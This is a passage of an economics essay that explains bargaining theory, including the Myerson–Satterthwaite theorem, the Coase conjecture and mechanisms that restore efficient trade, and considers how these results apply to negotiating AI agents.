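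A peaceful procedure of this kind can't give B more for having a low cost of fighting. If low-cost types received more on average and nobody ever fought, high-cost types would imitate them. Fey and Ramsay concluded that more determined states can expect better terms than less determined ones only if there is some risk of war. A party that can make a final offer also has little reason to accept arbitration. In the example, A would get 50 from the arbitrator but averages 61 by gambling on a final offer.

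The problem is harder when the parties hide their strength. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and both know that fighting costs A 10 and B 25. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only it knows which. Equally matched parties have even odds, and a strong party beats a weak one 90 percent of the time. A strong party therefore wins 70 percent of the time on average, so a strong A expects 60 from fighting, a strong B expects 45, and neither will settle for less. In a procedure that never leads to a fight, a weak party can imitate a strong one, so it must receive as much on average. A must then average at least 60 and B at least 45, whether they are strong or weak. Those shares add up to 105, so no procedure can always prevent a fight here.

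No arbitrator, mediator or sequence of offers can solve this as long as each party is free to reject the result and fight. Fey and Ramsay proved that this is true in general whenever the strongest types' combined expected winnings exceed the amount in dispute by more than the total cost of fighting. Here, the strongest types expect to win a combined 140 before costs, which is 40 more than the amount in dispute, so a peaceful split would be possible if fighting cost at least 40 in total instead of 35.

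### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Fey and Ramsay built on a theorem about trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller who owns a single indivisible object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. The seller's valuation works like a cost, since it is what the seller gives up by selling. The theorem assumes that:

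- The two valuations are independent of each other, and each can fall anywhere within its own interval.
- The intervals overlap, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile.
- Both parties are risk-neutral, which means that they care only about their average gain.
- Participation is voluntary, so each party, knowing its own valuation, must expect at least as much from bargaining as from staying away.
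- No outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

The overlap matters because if the buyer's lowest possible value were above the seller's highest possible cost, any fixed price in between would always produce a trade. The theorem also requires every valuation within each interval to be possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite gave an example in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2, which either side can refuse, then produces every worthwhile trade. But if all the valuations in between have even a tiny probability, no procedure is fully efficient.

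The proof begins with the *revelation principle*, which makes it possible to cover every bargaining procedure at once. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, one can imagine a trusted intermediary who privately asks each party for its valuation and then plays that party's equilibrium strategy on its behalf. If a party could gain by lying to the intermediary, it could also have gained by playing differently in the original game, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. Any result that bargaining can achieve is therefore also achievable by a procedure in which both parties do best by reporting honestly, so Myerson and Satterthwaite needed to examine only those procedures.

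The next step is to calculate how much a seller must earn to report their cost honestly. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and that every worthwhile trade takes place. A seller who reports a cost of 41 sells 59 percent of the time. A seller whose true cost is 40 could report 41 and receive the same payments as a seller whose cost really is 41, while spending 1 less on each sale. The seller with a cost of 40 will therefore report honestly only if doing so earns at least 0.59 more on average than a seller with a cost of 41 earns. By the same calculation, a seller with a cost of 41 must earn at least 0.58 more than one with a cost of 42, and so on up to a cost of 100, where the seller must gain at least zero on average to participate voluntarily.

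These steps add up to about 18 for a seller with a cost of 40. Economists call this an *information rent*, the gain a party must receive because others can't distinguish it from a type with less to gain from trading. The buyer's value is above 40 in 60 percent of cases, and in those cases it exceeds the cost by 30 on average, so the average gain from trading with this seller is also 18, and the seller must receive all of it. By the same reasoning, each buyer must receive the entire average gain from trading with that buyer.

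Efficient trade produces an average gain of about 16.7 over all sellers and buyers, but the rents average 33.3, so an outsider would have to add at least 16.7 to cover the difference. In general, the smallest subsidy is the integral of *F*(*t*)[1 − *G*(*t*)] over the prices *t* at which the intervals overlap, where *F*(*t*) is the probability that the seller's cost is below *t* and 1 − *G*(*t*) is the probability that the buyer's value is above it. Their product is the probability that a price of *t* would suit both. This is positive where the intervals overlap, so the subsidy must be positive too.

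### How much trade is lost

Without a subsidy, the only way to reduce the rents is to give up some worthwhile trades. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a simple procedure in which this happens, often called a split-the-difference auction. The buyer and seller submit sealed prices at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise, they don't trade.

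The seller has a reason to ask for more than their cost, and the buyer has a reason to offer less than their value. If the price is set halfway between the ask and the offer, a seller who asks for one unit more raises the sale price by half a unit, but loses the sale if the buyer's offer was only just high enough. When costs and values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, there is an equilibrium in which the seller asks for two-thirds of their cost plus 25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of their value plus 8⅓. A seller with a cost of 40 then asks for 51.7. A buyer with a value of 60 offers 48.3, so they don't trade, even though trading would have gained them 20 in total. A buyer with a value of 70 offers 55, and they trade at 53.3.

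The parties trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25, a quarter of the range. They miss 7/16 of the worthwhile trades, or about 44 percent. But the missed trades would have produced average gains of only about 12, compared with 50 for the completed ones, so the auction captures 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84 percent.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that in this case, no equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining game without outside money does better on average, even if the game allows long discussions or many rounds of offers. But 27/32 is a maximum, and bargainers may do much worse. In another equilibrium of the same auction, the seller always asks for 100 and the buyer always offers 0, so they never trade, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

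In this example, a simple fixed price of 50 that each party can accept or refuse still captures three-quarters of the possible gains. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that the loss from private information is at most half of the possible gains whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites many results showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. Subsidies or shared ownership can also help, but they change the conditions of the theorem.

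### What greater intelligence would change

The buyers and sellers in the theorem already reason perfectly. They know how likely each valuation is, work out their best strategies and correctly anticipate each other's. They still miss worthwhile trades because they can gain by misrepresenting their valuations, and more intelligent agents would have the same incentive. Anyone who expects capable agents to do better has to identify an assumption of the theorem that their capabilities would change. For instance, the theorem assumes that agents can't prove their valuations, which more capable agents might be able to do.

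Capable agents might also have less private information, because others could predict their valuations from public evidence. Suppose both valuations were known to lie between 45 and 55 instead of between 0 and 100. In the best equilibrium, the parties would still miss 7/16 of the worthwhile trades, but they would trade whenever the gain was at least 2.5. The average loss from missed trades would fall from 2.6 units to 0.26.

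This counts against the claim that sufficiently capable agents would *always* bargain efficiently, because the theorem applies if any overlap remains. Losses could still shrink towards zero as agents become more capable. That depends on whether agents get better at predicting each other faster than they get better at being unpredictable, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### People who talk before they bargain

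Experiments broadly support the theory when people bargain without talking. In *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998), subjects played 50 rounds of the split-the-difference auction in settings where the theory predicted heavy shading. Their prices matched Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium well. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, a report on eight experiments, also found behaviour that roughly matched the linear strategies, and subjects captured a large part of the possible gains.

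In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) let subjects communicate before submitting their prices. The pairs did better than any equilibrium allows, especially when they talked face to face. Valley and colleagues attributed this to "dyadic" strategies, in which a pair agrees on a single price that reflects both valuations and both then submit it. In *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining*, McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman compared face-to-face talk, written messages and no communication to find out how talking helps bargainers outperform economic predictions. As their title suggests, they were interested in how one person's openness encourages the other's.

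These results don't contradict the theorem, which already allows for talk. If the pairs did better than any equilibrium allows, some of them must have passed up a chance to gain by misleading their partner. Suppose both parties state their valuations and agree to trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's is higher. If both are honest, they make every worthwhile trade. But a buyer who expects the seller to be honest does best by claiming only two-thirds of their true valuation. In the example with valuations from 0 to 100, this raises the buyer's average gain by a third but prevents a third of the worthwhile trades.

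Agents who lie whenever lying benefits them could not sustain the human result. Each would expect the other to distort its claims, so their talk would become as uninformative as B's announcement about its costs. People may avoid such lies because they dislike lying, particularly face to face, or because they want to return a partner's openness. Developers could give an AI agent a similar disposition, but it would lose out to partners who exploited its honesty unless it could tell which of them were honest too. A more intelligent agent without that disposition might only be better at recognizing when lying would benefit it.

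Some evidence suggests that language models already benefit from concealing their private information when they bargain. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations between five frontier models in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026). Each model had a private limit on the price it could accept, and could send messages as well as binding offers. The most successful model made aggressive opening offers and then conceded gradually, winning the largest share of the gains and closing the most deals. A cautious model that conceded quickly did worst as a buyer on both measures.

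Even the strongest models left some gains from trade unrealised, which Bergemann and colleagues relate to the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. Strategic concealment may not explain the whole shortfall, because language models also make plain mistakes, such as accepting deals at a loss. The researchers then trained two smaller models to bargain. Training on example negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but made them close fewer deals. Further training by trial and error against a fixed opponent brought the number of deals back up but reduced the increase in their share.

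## Whether faster offers remove delay: the Coase conjecture

In the examples so far, the bargainers had only one chance to agree. A fought as soon as B turned down its offer, and the buyer and seller didn't trade if the buyer's sealed bid was below the seller's sealed price. Real bargainers can usually try again. If a buyer refuses a high price, the seller can name a lower one, and two AI agents could exchange thousands of offers in the time a person takes to read one. We might expect such agents to find nearly every worthwhile trade and lose almost nothing to delay.

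Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, gave the classic argument that faster offers remove delay. He considered a monopolist selling a durable good that each customer buys only once. After the customers who value the good most have bought it, the seller gains by cutting the price to reach the others. Customers foresee the cut and wait for it, so the seller in effect competes with its future self. Coase conjectured that if the seller could change the price very often, the price would fall almost at once to about the cost of production, and nearly everyone who valued the good above its cost would buy it.

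*Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture* (Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson, 1985) describes a supplier of mineral water who pumps at no cost and can change the price at will. Customers who know that the price will be low in a moment have no reason to pay a high one now, so the supplier can't charge each customer nearly what the water is worth to them by starting high and cutting the price quickly.

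The same reasoning applies to a single buyer, because a seller facing one buyer who has a 60 percent chance of valuing the good highly has the same problem as a seller facing a market where 60 percent of customers value it highly.

### A seller who can always cut the price

Suppose the seller's cost is 0, and the buyer's value is 10 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4. Only the buyer knows this value. Trade is always worthwhile, and the average gain from it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6.

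A seller who must commit to one price earns 6 on average by charging 10, and 4 by charging 4. The seller therefore charges 10 and never sells to the low-value buyer, which wastes an average of 1.6 of the 7.6 in possible gains from trade.

The seller can now make a new offer after each refusal. Gains are worth less the later they arrive, which economists describe with a *discount factor*, the fraction of a gain's value that remains if it arrives one round later. With a factor of 0.9, a gain of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now.

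A price of 10 no longer works. If every high-value buyer accepted it, the seller would infer from a refusal that the buyer's value was 4 and cut the price to 4. A high-value buyer would therefore gain nothing by paying 10, but 6 by waiting one round. With a discount factor of δ, that gain is worth 6δ today, so the most this buyer will pay one round before the last is 10 − 6δ. By the same reasoning, the price *k* rounds before the last is 10 − 6δ<sup>*k*</sup>.

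| Rounds before the last | Price with a factor of 0.9 | Price with a factor of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| 2 | 5.14 | 4.12 |
| 5 | 6.46 | 4.29 |

In this example the seller uses only two rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, the seller asks for 4.60 in the first round, which every high-value buyer accepts, and 4 in the second. The seller earns 4.20 on average, down from 6, but delay wastes only 0.16 in total instead of 1.6. With a discount factor of 0.99, the seller earns 4.02 and delay wastes 0.016.

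The seller could try to prolong the bargaining by opening at 5.14. Not every high-value buyer would accept, because if they all did, the next price would be 4 and they would have done better to wait. The seller would prefer to charge 4.60 next only if enough high-value buyers were still holding out, so the opening price can succeed at most a third of the time. In those cases the seller earns an extra 0.54, which adds 0.18 on average. But all the other sales happen a round later, which costs the seller about 0.27.

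Greater patience doesn't change this conclusion. It reduces what the seller loses by waiting an extra round, but it also brings the prices closer to 4, so the extra round earns less. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) gives a limit on the number of rounds that holds for every discount factor. In this example, the limit is two rounds, the smallest *n* for which 0.4 × (5/3)<sup>*n*</sup> is at least 1. Here 0.4 is the chance of a low value, and 5/3 is the high value divided by the difference between the two values.

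If the chance of a low value were only 0.05, the limit would be six rounds. With a discount factor of 0.99, the seller would open at 4.29, despite being 95 percent sure that the buyer valued the good at 10. Because the limit stays at six however quickly offers are made, the negotiation would take at most six seconds with one offer a second, and at most six milliseconds with one offer a millisecond.

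### The proofs and the gap

The example has a *gap* between the seller's cost of 0 and the buyer's lowest possible value of 4. In *Infinite-horizon models of bargaining with one-sided incomplete information*, Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole (1985) showed that when there is a gap and only the seller makes offers, the bargaining has an equilibrium, and almost always only one. Gul and colleagues reached this result under weaker assumptions and proved Coase's conjecture that, as the time between offers shrinks to zero, the opening price approaches the buyer's lowest possible value and the delay before trade approaches zero.

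The gap matters because it guarantees a last round. Once the seller is pessimistic enough about how much the buyer will pay, selling for certain at 4 is better than bargaining further, and one can work backwards from that round to the opening price.

Without a gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's lowest possible value, there is no last round. Suppose the seller's cost is 0 and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. However low the price has fallen, the buyer might still accept a slightly lower one. Gul and colleagues thought this case more relevant because a seller who keeps cutting the price will eventually reach customers who value the good at barely more than it costs to supply.

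The conjecture still holds in this case if buyers' strategies are *stationary*, meaning that whether they accept a price depends only on that price, not earlier ones. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that at 10 percent annual interest, the seller would open at about 4.2 if offers came weekly and 1.6 if they came daily. Their formula gives about 0.0002 for an offer every millisecond.

But buyers might also consider the seller's past prices. Ausubel and Deneckere showed in 1989 that the seller can then keep almost all of a monopolist's profit. The seller opens at 50 and lowers the price very slowly, and buyers expect this to continue. If the seller cuts the price faster than planned, buyers will expect it to collapse as Coase predicted and will refuse to pay more than the collapsed price. The seller therefore keeps to the slow path. Faster offers make that path easier to sustain because they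 reduce what the seller could earn after a collapse. In the extreme case, buyers with values below 50 hardly ever trade, and the parties lose about a quarter of the possible gains.

Equilibria of this kind can produce almost any outcome between immediate trade and monopoly pricing, so the theory no longer predicts that fast bargaining is efficient. Ausubel and colleagues argue that economists shouldn't exclude these equilibria just by assumption. In these equilibria, each party already responds as well as it can to the other, so greater intelligence wouldn't rule them out.

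Who makes the offers also matters. If the buyer makes all of them, the buyer offers the seller's cost and the seller accepts at once, whether or not there is a gap. *Only Time Will Tell* (2020) notes that when the parties take turns, delay is possible even with a gap, because a seller can take an unexpected counteroffer as a sign of weakness. Ausubel and Deneckere found that without a gap, the buyer never makes a serious counteroffer if strategies are stationary and offers come quickly enough. A serious counteroffer would reveal that the buyer's value is high and let the seller demand about half of it, whereas a buyer who makes none soon gets a much lower price. If values are spread evenly and interest is 10 percent a year, offers less than 21 months apart are quick enough.

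### Delays that fast offers don't shorten

Strikes last longer than Coase's argument suggests. In the simplest account, the union doesn't know how much the firm can afford, and lowers its demands until the firm accepts. If the union can make a new demand every day, the two sides should agree quickly. Ausubel and colleagues report that strikes occur in only 10 to 20 percent of contract negotiations, but that those in the United States have lasted about 40 days on average. In a documentary about General Motors' 1984 talks in Canada, a union leader says that he might believe the company had no more to give "after a month, but not after five days". Repeating the offer more often would presumably not have convinced him any sooner.

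One explanation, which Ausubel and colleagues credit to Hart, is that a strike costs little until the firm's inventories run out. Another is that one side may know something that affects what the deal is worth to the other. Suppose a seller knows whether a machine is good or bad, but the buyer doesn't. A bad machine is worth 0 to the seller and 4 to the buyer, while a good one is worth 8 to the seller and 10 to the buyer. If 60 percent of the machines are bad, a machine is worth 6.4 to the buyer on average. The buyer would therefore lose money on average by offering 8 straight away, and the owner of a good machine won't accept less.

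Deneckere and Liang (2006) found what happens in such cases when the buyer makes all the offers, arbitrarily fast. In this example, 40 percent of sellers, all with bad machines, sell at once for 2. The others wait until delay has destroyed three-quarters of the value of a deal, and then sell for 8. The wait must be this long because otherwise every owner of a bad machine would hold out for 8. Two-thirds of the remaining machines are good, so they are worth 8 on average and the buyer can afford that price. At 10 percent interest, the wait is about 14 years. If offers come faster, the buyer makes more of them during the wait, but the wait does not get shorter.

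The delay wastes 1.2 of the 3.2 that the parties could gain on average. Any voluntary procedure without outside money would lose some of that gain here, but this bargaining loses more than necessary. If the average machine were worth at least 8 to the buyer, Coase's conjecture would hold again.

Board and Pycia (2014) found another exception, which arises when buyers have an alternative to buying from the seller. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example, who values the good at 10 or 4, can leave at any time for an alternative worth 1. A low-value buyer will then pay at most 3. If this buyer expects the price to fall to 3 in the next round, waiting would bring a gain of only 1, which the buyer can get immediately by leaving, so the buyer doesn't wait. Anyone still bargaining after a refusal must therefore have a high value, and the seller, knowing this, has no reason to cut the price. The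 seller charges 9 from the start. A high-value buyer pays it, a low-value buyer leaves, and the parties lose 1.2 on average however quickly they can exchange offers. Capable agents with many potential trading partners could often be in this position.

Speed helps least when both sides have private information. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem still applies however fast the offers come, because delaying a trade until half its value is gone is equivalent to trading with probability one half. Ausubel and Deneckere proved in 1993 that when costs and values are uniformly distributed, the parties can get arbitrarily close to the largest expected gains from trade that the theorem allows, even if only one side makes offers.

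When the seller also has a secret, very fast offers can prevent nearly all trade, even though they make bargaining almost perfectly efficient when only the buyer has one. Cramton (1984), in a paper also called *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, described an equilibrium in which low-cost sellers make serious offers early, while high-cost sellers wait to show that their costs are high. Ausubel and Deneckere later showed that in equilibria like this one, the chance of any trade falls towards zero as offers become faster. Once a seller has revealed a low cost, Coase's argument applies and the price collapses, so the seller earns almost nothing. Low-cost sellers would therefore rather pose as high-cost ones, and sellers whose costs really are high have to wait extremely long to set themselves apart.

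### What waiting costs a piece of software

For people, the discount factor usually reflects interest and impatience. At 10 percent a year, a millisecond's delay reduces the value of a payoff by about three parts in a trillion, so software that exchanged offers every millisecond would have a discount factor almost equal to 1. The factor can also include the risk that the opportunity disappears while the parties bargain. If that risk depends on how much time passes, faster offers reduce it too.

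Other costs depend on the number of rounds. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the other side walks away after each refusal, the factor is 0.9 whether a round takes a month or a millisecond. In the first two-value example, this risk would still waste only 0.16. But when both sides have private valuations and each round costs a fixed amount, such as a fee for every message, waiting costs all types the same, so a party can't reveal its type by waiting. Ausubel and colleagues report that in Perry's 1986 model of this case, the side with the lower bargaining cost makes essentially a monopolist's offer, which the other side either accepts immediately or refuses, ending the bargaining. As a result, too few trades take place.

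An AI agent's patience also need not match its owner's. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had language models bargain over supply contracts, with each side told the other's discount factor (from 0.4 to 0.9). They point out that models exchange offers in seconds, while the real delay to a business depends on things like human review and approval. The owner can therefore set the agent's patience independently of what delay costs the business. This choice can greatly affect how the parties split the gains. The stated discount factors accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the split that the experiment's design could explain.

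A seller might well choose an agent that is more patient than the buyer. Coase's argument works when both sides are about equally patient. If only the seller's side becomes more patient, it can spread price cuts over more rounds, and an impatient buyer who values the good highly will pay more to avoid waiting for them.

### Agents that can hold to a price

A seller would do better still by making itself unable to cut the price. Stokey showed in 1979 that the best plan for a seller who can commit fully to future prices is to charge the monopoly price and never lower it. In the example, a seller whose code verifiably refused anything below 10 would again earn 6 instead of about 4, and the parties would again waste 1.6.

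This is a problem for the optimistic argument about capable agents. Its third premise is that they can bind themselves, but Coase's route to efficiency depends on a seller who can't. An agent that can make any promise credible can also credibly promise to turn down worthwhile trades, and it can profit from this when the other side has private information. Even a temporary promise can cause delay. An agent that can send an offer every millisecond but binds itself to one a month bargains as though each round lasted a month.

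Sellers may not even need to bind their future selves. In *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture*, Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes (2023) studied a seller who can offer contracts that run over several periods, and who decides each period whether to keep the previous contract or replace it. The buyer's value is either high or low, as in the example. They found that the seller's profit stays above the low value by an amount that doesn't vanish, however patient the parties are. This implies some waste, because if both types of buyer always traded immediately, a high-value buyer could get the low-value buyer's terms by behaving the same way, and the seller could never earn more than the low value.

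Production costs can have a similar effect. *The Durable Goods Monopolist and Consistency with Increasing Costs* (Kahn 1986) considers a monopolist whose unit costs rise with the rate of production. Even without any power to commit, this seller takes longer than is efficient to supply the efficient quantity. Buyers know that producing everything at once would be expensive, so they have less reason to expect a sudden fall in price. An AI agent selling computing time or manufactured goods could face this constraint however fast it negotiates.

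## Rules of exchange that restore efficiency when claims cannot be checked

Changing the rules of bargaining, or the position the parties start from, can do more to restore efficiency than speeding up offers, which leaves the parties with the same reasons to lie. Economists have found that dropping almost any one of the conditions of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem can restore full or nearly full efficiency, even when nobody can check what the parties claim. But each remedy needs something that bargainers may not have, such as a rich outsider or a contract signed early.

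### An outsider who pays

The theorem assumes that no outsider adds money. If one does, the parties can use Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments. The buyer reports a value, the seller reports a cost, and the object changes hands if the value is higher. The buyer then pays the reported cost, and the seller receives the reported value. With a cost of 40 and a value of 70, the buyer pays 40, the seller receives 70, and the outsider adds the remaining 30.

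Each party now does best by reporting honestly, whatever the other reports. The seller's report affects whether they trade but not how much the seller receives if they do. A seller with a cost of 40 wants to trade whenever the buyer reports more than 40, and an honest report ensures this. Neither party needs to know how likely the other's possible valuations are.

Each party receives the entire gain from trade, so the outsider has to add the same amount. When valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the gain averages (100 − *c*)²/200 for a seller with a cost of *c*, and 16.7 over all costs (1/6 if the scale runs from 0 to 1). The outsider therefore pays no more than the smallest subsidy possible under the theorem. The outsider can't recover this subsidy through an entry fee, because a seller with a cost of 100 or a buyer with a value of 0 gains nothing from bargaining and would refuse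 to pay.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also considered a broker who profits from the parties' wish to trade. With these valuations, the broker's most profitable rule allows only trades that gain at least 50 and yields half of the possible gains.

A subsidy can also prevent a war. In the earlier dispute with hidden strength, a strong A demanded 60 and a strong B demanded 45, so an outsider who added 5 to the prize of 100 could satisfy both. But Fey and Ramsay point out that when fighting costs little, the subsidy may have to be nearly as large as the prize.

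A government or trading platform might pay such subsidies for dealings between ordinary AI agents, but the most powerful agents may have nobody richer to subsidize them. The buyer and seller could also collude. If the buyer reports 100 and the seller reports 0, the outsider adds 100, which the two can share. Agents that make side deals easily, as the optimistic argument says capable agents would, are the most likely to do this.

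### Contracts signed before anyone knows their type

The theorem assumes that each party can refuse to take part after learning its own valuation. In 1979, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet showed that parties who commit to taking part before they learn their valuations can trade efficiently without outside money. Under their mechanism, each party's payment is based on the average effect of its report on the other party.

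In the example with valuations from 0 to 100, a buyer who reports *v* could pay a seller who reports *c* the amount 25 + (*v*² − *c*²)/200, whether or not they trade. If the amount is negative, the seller pays the buyer. If the buyer's true value is 60, reporting 61 raises the payment by about 0.6 and the chance of getting the object by one percentage point. That extra chance is also worth 0.6 to the buyer, so the buyer gains nothing by exaggerating. The same is true for the seller.

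Before they know their valuations, each party expects to gain 8.3 from this contract. After learning them, a buyer with a value below about 41 or a seller with a cost above about 59 expects to lose and would rather withdraw. The contract therefore works only if these parties can be held to it. Its payments also depend on the probability of each valuation, so the parties have to agree on those probabilities, which economists call having a *common prior*.

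Developers could sign such contracts before training their agents or giving them tasks, which would suit dealings they can foresee. The contracts would probably help less in an unexpected dispute between agents that already know their own strength, because an agent can't easily convince others that it has forgotten what it knows.

### Starting with shared ownership

In the theorem, one party owns the whole object at the start. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, found that when several partners each own a share, as when siblings inherit a house, efficient trade is possible as long as nobody's share is too large.

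Suppose two partners each own half of a machine, and each values the whole machine at anywhere from 0 to 100. They submit sealed bids for the whole machine, and the higher bidder buys the other's half for half of the average bid. In one equilibrium, each bids two-thirds of their value plus 16.7. If their values are 60 and 80, they bid 56.7 and 70, and the second partner pays the first 31.7. The first gives up a half they value at 30, and the second gains a half they value at 40. Because both use the same bidding rule, the machine always goes to the partner who values it more.

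An ordinary seller always has a reason to overstate their value, and an ordinary buyer has a reason to understate it. A partner doesn't know whether they will buy or sell. One with a value of 90 will probably buy and so bids only 76.7, while one with a value of 10 will probably sell and so bids 23.3. A partner with a value of 50 is equally likely to buy or sell and bids exactly 50. This partner gains the least from the auction and needs no reward for honesty, and the others need only modest rewards. With equal shares, the information rents total 8.3 on average, well below the average gain of 16.7 from giving the machine to the right partner.

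| Division of the machine at the start | Average rents required | Average gain available |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| 70–30 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| 79–21 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 90–10 | 24.3 | 16.7 |
| 100–0 | 33.3 | 16.7 |

In this example, the larger share can therefore be as high as 79 percent. Cramton and colleagues' limit rises slowly with the number of partners, to 82 percent with 20 and 88 percent with 200. When shares are unequal, they add a payment to the partner with the larger share before the bidding.

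Efficiency also depends on the rules. Many partnership agreements let one side name a price at which the other must either buy or sell. With equal shares, a partner who values the machine at 80 does best to name a price of 65 for the whole. A partner who values it at 70 will then buy it, even though the first partner values it more. Lotteries are also inefficient, even if the winner can resell, because they replace many part-owners with a single owner. Cramton and colleagues suggested that applicants for American mobile-telephone licences, which regulators planned to allocate by lottery, would do better to pool their chances and hold an auction among themselves.

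Two AIs with similar chances of winning an unowned resource are in much the same position as equal partners, so they may find it easier to divide the resource than a buyer and seller would. They would have to agree on those chances and commit to the outcome before seeing the bids, because a bidder sometimes regrets the result. For example, if one partner values the whole resource at 10 and the other at 20, the second pays 13.3 for the first partner's half, which is worth only 10 to the second.

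### Side bets on related information

The theorem also assumes that the parties' valuations are independent, but in practice they are often related. Crémer and McLean showed in 1988 that an auctioneer can use even a weak relation between bidders' valuations to make them report honestly, without letting them profit from their private information. McAfee and Reny extended the result to a much wider range of settings in 1992.

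Suppose B could gain 20 by claiming that fighting would cost it little, as in the earlier dispute. Each party's cost is equally likely to be high or low, and the two costs match 80 percent of the time. The mechanism can make B bet that A will report the same cost as B does. B receives 7 if the reports match and pays 28 if they don't. If A reports honestly, an honest B breaks even on average, since 0.8 × 7 = 0.2 × 28. A lying B matches A's report only 20 percent of the time and loses 21 on average, more than the 20 it gains from the lie. The bet works because B's type, here its true cost, affects what it expects A to report. With more than two types, it also requires that no type's expectations be a weighted average of the others'.

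The bet must be larger when the parties' costs are less closely related. If the costs matched only 51 percent of the time, B would have to receive 490 for a match and pay 510 otherwise, to settle a dispute over 100. A party without 510 can't make this bet. A risk-averse party would want compensation for taking it, which could easily exceed what the settlement saves. And if the parties had overestimated the odds of a match, and the true figure were 50 percent, an honest B would lose 10 on average.

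Advanced AIs would probably have plenty of related information, particularly if their developers trained them on similar data. They would have more trouble getting the wealth to cover large bets, agreeing precisely on the odds, and finding someone to make the loser pay.

Side bets fail when parties are risk-averse, but other departures from the theorem's simple preferences can help restore efficiency. The theorem assumes that an extra unit of money is worth the same to a party however much it already has. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that without this assumption, efficient trade is usually possible if the parties' preferences don't depend too strongly on what they privately know.

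### Many decisions at once

Many negotiations cover several matters together, such as those over patent portfolios or over labour contracts that set wages, benefits and working conditions (Figueroa 2026, *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*). Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, showed that parties facing many similar and independent decisions can make nearly all of them efficiently by limiting how often each party may make each claim.

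In one of their examples, rescaled here, the buyer's value for an object is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, and the seller's cost is equally likely to be 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. If they bargain over 100 such objects, the buyer must claim each value exactly 20 times, and the seller must claim each cost exactly 20 times. Whenever the buyer's claim is higher than the seller's, they trade the object at a price midway between the two claims.

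A buyer who understates one value must now overstate another. If the buyer swaps its claims for an object worth 100 and one worth 20, its expected payments still total 78, because it has made the same pair of claims. But an honest buyer expects to receive objects worth 104 in total, while the dishonest one expects only 40, since it will certainly get the object worth 20 and will usually miss the one worth 100. Because of the quota, the buyer can't reduce its total expected payment by lying, and a lie only makes it more likely to get the wrong object.

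The quotas force some lies, because a buyer rarely has exactly 20 objects of each value. In this example, an honest buyer would have to misreport about 8 percent of values with 100 objects and less than 1 percent with 10,000. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that the average result approaches the efficient one in every equilibrium, and that the method can also work without payments. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected one of the published bounds but confirmed the main theorem. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined version for buyers and sellers, with losses that shrink exponentially as the number of objects grows.

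This remedy suits AI agents, since a pair of them could trade thousands of times a day. It still needs a common prior, and an agent could profit by misleading others about its typical valuations before anyone sets the quotas. The valuations also have to be independent, because if a shortage of computing power raised the value of every object, the quotas would force an honest buyer to understate most of them. The method also doesn't help with a single decisive dispute.

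### Many traders

Many traders competing at once can have a similar effect on a single purchase. In a *double auction*, many buyers and sellers submit sealed prices, and the auctioneer chooses one price at which supply equals demand. A seller who exaggerates their minimum price benefits only if that price happens to set the market price, and otherwise risks losing the sale to a rival.

Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams showed in 1994 that with *m* traders on each side, exaggeration shrinks at least as fast as 1/*m* and the share of the gains lost at least as fast as 1/*m*². The loss shrinks faster because less exaggeration reduces both the number of trades the auction misses and the value of those trades. Cramton and colleagues report a calculation by Gresik and Satterthwaite that, with evenly spread valuations and the best possible mechanism, six traders on each side capture 99.31 percent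 of the gains, compared with 84 percent for a single pair.

Markets like this seem quite achievable for AI agents that trade standard goods, and they need no outside subsidy. But only independent traders count, and a thousand copies of one agent that all serve the same owner can coordinate their bids and act as a single trader. Two AIs disputing a unique resource have no one else to trade with.

### When a party can always fight

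Most of these remedies require a party to accept a result it may dislike. In *Mechanism design goes to war*, Fey and Ramsay (2009) asked what happens if either side can look at a proposed settlement and then go to war instead.

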